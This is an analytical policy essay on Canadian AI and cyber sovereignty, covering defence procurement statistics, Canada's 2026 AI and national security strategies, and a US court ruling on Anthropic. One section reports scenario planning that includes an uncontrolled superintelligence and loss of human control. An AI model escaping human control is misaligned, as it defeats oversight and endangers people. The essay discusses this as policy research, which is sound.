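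Araya and Mavinkurve also point out that the federal directive on automated decision-making, which is meant to reduce harm from AI in government, exempts national security systems. They want security leaders to write their own data strategy, with the Pentagon's 2020 strategy as an example. This would cost far less than a national cloud and would apply to the systems where a bad decision could do the most damage.

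### How much cyber technology Ottawa buys abroad

The case for buying Canadian relies heavily on one source, a 2019 report by the defence industry association CADSI. Araya and Mavinkurve cite it for the claim that the federal government buys about 90 per cent of its cyber technology from large foreign suppliers. They also cite it for the claim that the Department of National Defence made 60 per cent of its purchases abroad, rising to 94 per cent for information and communications technology (ICT) security. Rohozinski once listed a seat on CADSI's board.

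CADSI's *From Bullets to Bytes* supports only the second claim. Its researchers examined 90,839 National Defence transactions in "cyber and adjacent areas", worth $17.7 billion over five years, and found the 60 and 94 per cent shares. The 90 per cent figure does not appear in the study. It may be a rounded version of the 94 per cent, but the study did not count other departments' purchases, so it does not support a claim about the whole government.

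Even the 94 per cent is hard to interpret. CADSI does not explain whether it counted contracts or dollars, or what makes a supplier foreign. A Canadian reseller of American software and an American firm with engineers in Ottawa could each count as Canadian or foreign. CADSI also does not say how much of the $17.7 billion went on ICT security. By its own estimate, the whole government spent about $1 billion a year on traditional IT security, so ICT security's share of the total was probably well under a third. Applying the 94 per cent to the full $17.7 billion would therefore give a figure that is much too high.

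| Claim | Whose purchases | Support in CADSI's 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of cyber technology is foreign | Federal government | None |
| 60% of purchases are foreign | National Defence, cyber and adjacent areas | Yes, over five years |
| 94% of purchases are foreign | National Defence, ICT security only | Yes, over the same period |

CADSI has an obvious interest in the answer. It admits that its conclusions favour domestic firms, and 55 per cent of the 70 experts it interviewed came from the private sector. Tech Newsday's *Canada’s allies buy more Canadian cybersecurity products than Ottawa does, parliament told* reports that CADSI's president urged MPs to use government purchasing to help Canadian companies grow.

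The high foreign share could reflect a shortage of Canadian suppliers as much as neglect by Ottawa. CADSI found fewer than 30 companies in the country's cyber defence industry and could not verify the claims of another 19. But its 94 per cent figure is for ICT security, a more ordinary market in which it counted 201 Canadian firms. At least some Canadian companies can evidently compete, since CADSI puts the cybersecurity industry's 2018 exports at $1.1 billion out of $2.9 billion in sales.

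None of this establishes Araya and Mavinkurve's further claim that buying from foreign suppliers is a critical risk to national security. The risk depends on what Canada bought and how quickly it could replace it. An American antivirus subscription is easy to change, but a foreign system built into a warship's network may stay there for decades.

CADSI makes a better case when it describes how the government buys. Its researchers tried to register a cyber defence company as a federal supplier and had to deal with several agencies and three classification systems, none of which had a category for cyber security or cyber defence. Major military cyber programmes took between five and 20 years, while the leading Canadian firms could develop and deploy new products in ten months or less. A faster process would help those firms without a rule that favours them, and it would help the military even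 when the best product was foreign.

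## Does the case for a Canadian response to AI hold up in 2026?

The Canadian government now accepts that AI is a security matter and that the country relies too much on foreign suppliers. It published an AI strategy in June 2026 and a national security strategy in October. People still disagree about how much a country of Canada's size can do and about whether Ottawa is preparing for the right dangers.

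### The "AI for All" strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched "AI for All" on 4 June. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is mostly about getting Canadians to use AI. Only 12 per cent of businesses used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent by 2034. The commitments that matter most for security and sovereignty are:

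- a public supercomputer by 2031
- another $700 million to help smaller companies pay for Canadian compute
- a $500 million fund that can buy stakes in Canadian AI companies
- $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests models and tracks risks
- a larger Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany founded in February 2026 to share models, infrastructure and research.

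The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) claims that the strategy makes security and safety "paramount". But in August the Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research group, told four experts that the strategy was "silent" on security and military matters and asked them what Ottawa should consider. Da Mota (2026) gives the first answer in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*.

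The strategy does address national security, so calling it "silent" is wrong. In it, the government promises to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It plans AI research with the intelligence agencies on cyber defence and threat detection, and it wants investment in its priority industries to favour technology with both civilian and military uses. It also warns that dependence on foreign models could give others leverage, especially in defence. Some of the security work is in other documents, including the signals intelligence agency's *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and the defence department's own plan.

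But "paramount" is also wrong, because the government attaches almost no money to these promises apart from the $50 million for the safety institute, and it offers no rules for military AI. It promises 14 times as much for smaller companies' computing power as for the institute.

Branka Marijan, a CIGI senior fellow who also works at the peace research group Project Ploughshares, makes a more careful criticism in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*. She says Ottawa treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter, while Washington and Beijing treat it as a source of strategic advantage. She wants a policy on export controls, alliances, access to compute and military AI. She likes the alliance with Germany but thinks the government has not worked out what the partners will do together.

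The text mostly supports her view. In it, the government complains of "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies) but never mentions China or export controls. It does list 11 recent partnerships that cover AI. But nearly all its diplomacy is with friendly countries, and Marijan points out that stability in the Cold War also depended on talks between enemies.

### The national security strategy

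Canada has a new national security strategy, its first since 2004. Carney launched it on 29 October, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026). Shull and Wark had asked for a published strategy, among other things, nearly five years earlier in CIGI's 2021 report. The government will update the strategy at least every four years, according to *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

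The Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026) lists frontier AI among the country's challenges, alongside great-power rivalry, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. The government also names eight fields in which Canada needs "Strategic Capabilities". The first is emerging technologies, defined in a footnote to include cloud services and AI compute. Ottawa intends to build what it can at home and obtain the rest through reliable allies.

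That is far from a plan for AI. Five more detailed policies, including ones on defence and intelligence, are due to follow. In *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, Matthew da Mota (2026), research director at the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, complains that the government never says what sovereignty means in practice for cloud and AI. Da Mota would not count a company as Canadian if a foreign parent owned most of it.

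His test is clear, but a Canadian-owned firm that merely resold an American model would pass it. The government had come closer to a usable definition in June, when it said that sovereign infrastructure must run under Canadian control and law, and must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can withdraw. Almost nothing meets that definition if it is applied strictly, because the chips come from abroad.

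### From "many decades" to five years

Expectations of AI have changed greatly since CIGI's first project on national security. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security*, a CIGI paper by Daniel Araya and Meg King (2022), came out eight months before ChatGPT. It dealt with general AI in a footnote and reported broad agreement among experts that such AI, which can apply knowledge across many kinds of task without human help, was many decades away.

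On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office brought about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa to consider what AI might mean for national security by 2030. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the summary published in February 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) within five years. AGI would roughly match people at most mental work, and ASI would far surpass them.

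They built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many companies or states are at the frontier. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, and widely available | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
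| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many tasks but falls short of AGI | Upheaval, accidents, people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption, coordinate rules between countries |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control an ASI | War between them | Agreements to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI | Lasting global tyranny | Cooperation and checks on power, so that ASI serves everyone |
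| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls it | Human extinction | Cooperation to stop anyone building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They were not making forecasts. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence, at least by 2030, but included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and politicians are counting on that control. As with CIGI's earlier reports, neither the participants nor the government necessarily endorsed the text.

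They argue that governments should act now because even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or ASI in the next five years would be too dangerous to ignore. This is convincing for cheap precautions. Some measures, such as reporting AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers and hardening computer systems against attack, are what they call "no regrets", meaning useful in most futures. Others, such as emergency shutdown plans or international limits on how much work societies automate, are "necessary bets" on a particular scenario. They want governments to start on both. A shutdown plan costs little if nobody ever needs it, but limits on automation could cost a great deal, so a 5 per cent chance is a weaker argument for them.

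The 2026 report has held up better than the 2022 footnote. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 can complete software projects that take an expert several hours or days. AI models often do that already. This doesn't show that superintelligence is close, since progress in that scenario then runs into obstacles, but a government that still planned on "many decades" would be taking a large risk.

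The scenarios also complicate the case for sovereign AI. Canadian data centres would be useful in the first two, but they would help little if a foreign government or company controlled a superintelligence, and not at all if nobody controlled it. Canada's safety would then depend on agreements among the countries where the leading companies are based, chiefly the United States and China. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to do the preparatory work for agreements that those two countries could join later.

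Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security argues in the August forum that Canada should plan for AGI even though it will not build it, because a country in that position has every reason to shape the rules while it still can. He thinks Canada should name loss of control, concentration of power, great-power war and catastrophic misuse as security interests, each with a mandate and a budget. His argument gives Canada a reason to act, but he doesn't explain why Washington or Beijing would listen.

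These critics belong to a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Da Mota co-wrote the scenarios, Devlen cites them, and Marijan, like Rohozinski, holds a CIGI fellowship.

### Can a middle power own its AI?

The case probably doesn't hold up in full, and the Canadian government more or less agrees with Chatham House. In its June strategy, the government admits that foreign companies own and control most of the country's AI data centres and cloud services. It expects Canadian businesses to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and expects the big foreign cloud companies to supply much of that.

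Canada's public commitment is far smaller than what the largest technology companies plan to spend. Ottawa has committed a little over C$2 billion to compute, plus the new C$700 million, for a total of roughly US$2 billion over several years. For 2026 alone, Amazon plans about US$220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to US$205 billion, Microsoft about US$170 billion and Meta up to US$145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Together, the four companies would spend up to US$740 billion, or about as much each day as Canada has committed in total.

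The comparison is a little unfair because the companies serve customers worldwide, Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Canada's figure leaves out private money, which Ottawa hopes will make up most of the investment. Companies negotiating partnerships with the government have proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, and NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) reports that Ottawa has since proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity. But 850 megawatts is about 15 per cent of what the government thinks businesses will need, and less than the estimated 946 megawatts at a single American site, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI (September 2026) lists in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Canada could run a lot of important services on that much compute, but it could not keep up with the American companies in training frontier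 models.

Chatham House suggests four more realistic courses.

A country can specialize in one part of the supply chain and make itself indispensable there, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. This gives the country bargaining power. But it has to guess which parts will matter in the 2030s, spend heavily on them and then keep them. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

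A country can align itself with the United States or China in return for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to get good terms from the Americans. But the junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change.

Several countries can share the effort by pooling money, research and purchasing, as EU members do. Each member is then harder to isolate or bully, but the members have to trust each other, and those in the EU still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

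A country can **hedge** by using several suppliers and by building its own systems only where independence is essential. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but pays for Japanese-language models for its government. Hedging takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

Canada is trying to do most of these at once. Its alliance with Germany is a form of sharing. Under its "build-partner-buy" rule, Ottawa builds key systems at home where possible and otherwise works with allies or buys, which is close to hedging. In practice Canada is also aligned with the United States, because most of its cloud services come from there. It has done the least to specialize. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two areas, but Ottawa has picked five priority sectors, from farming to robotics, and also wants to support Canadian companies in everything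 from data centres to models.

Hedging seems best for most government work, with sharing for the expensive parts. Chatham House would reserve real independence for defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive public services, which is close to the selective approach that makes the most sense of Rohozinski's argument. Marijan warns that if each ally builds its own AI to its own standards, their armed forces and intelligence services may find it harder to work together.

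Some critics think the debate begins with the wrong question. Da Mota argues that Ottawa mistakes ownership for control, and that more Canadian compute would do nothing to stop deepfakes or poisoned training data from eroding people's trust in what they know. He would invest in secure public research data and set terms for how public institutions adopt AI. Ronald Deibert, Rohozinski's former research partner, would put regulating AI's harms first.

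Deibert's order of priorities has a lot in its favour. A Canadian chatbot can harm a child as easily as an American one, and a privacy law costs far less than a data centre. Ottawa has promised new privacy and online safety laws, though they won't protect anyone until Parliament passes them. But regulation doesn't keep a service running when a foreign supplier withdraws it, and dependence on foreign suppliers can make regulation harder. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that fears losing access to American AI may hesitate to regulate the companies that provide it.

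### What the Anthropic ruling implies

A recent case shows how seriously the US government takes its dependence on an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

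Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The case was about the Pentagon and an American supplier, so applying it to Canada is an inference. If the American military can reasonably distrust an American company because the company can change its models, a Canadian ministry has at least as much reason to be wary. Canada has less legal power over Anthropic than the US government does, and that government might press the company to alter or withdraw a model.

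This argument supports caution but doesn't prove a threat. A company that could tamper with a model won't necessarily do so, and Canada might well welcome the limits Anthropic asked for. Buying Canadian wouldn't remove the problem either, because Cohere, the Toronto company that Ottawa promotes as a national champion, can also influence its models. Control over changes would help, since a ministry that runs its own copy of a model can test each new version before switching to it.

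The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic could also affect Canada. A Canadian company that uses Claude in its work for the Pentagon might have to stop using it, whatever the Canadian government thinks of Anthropic.
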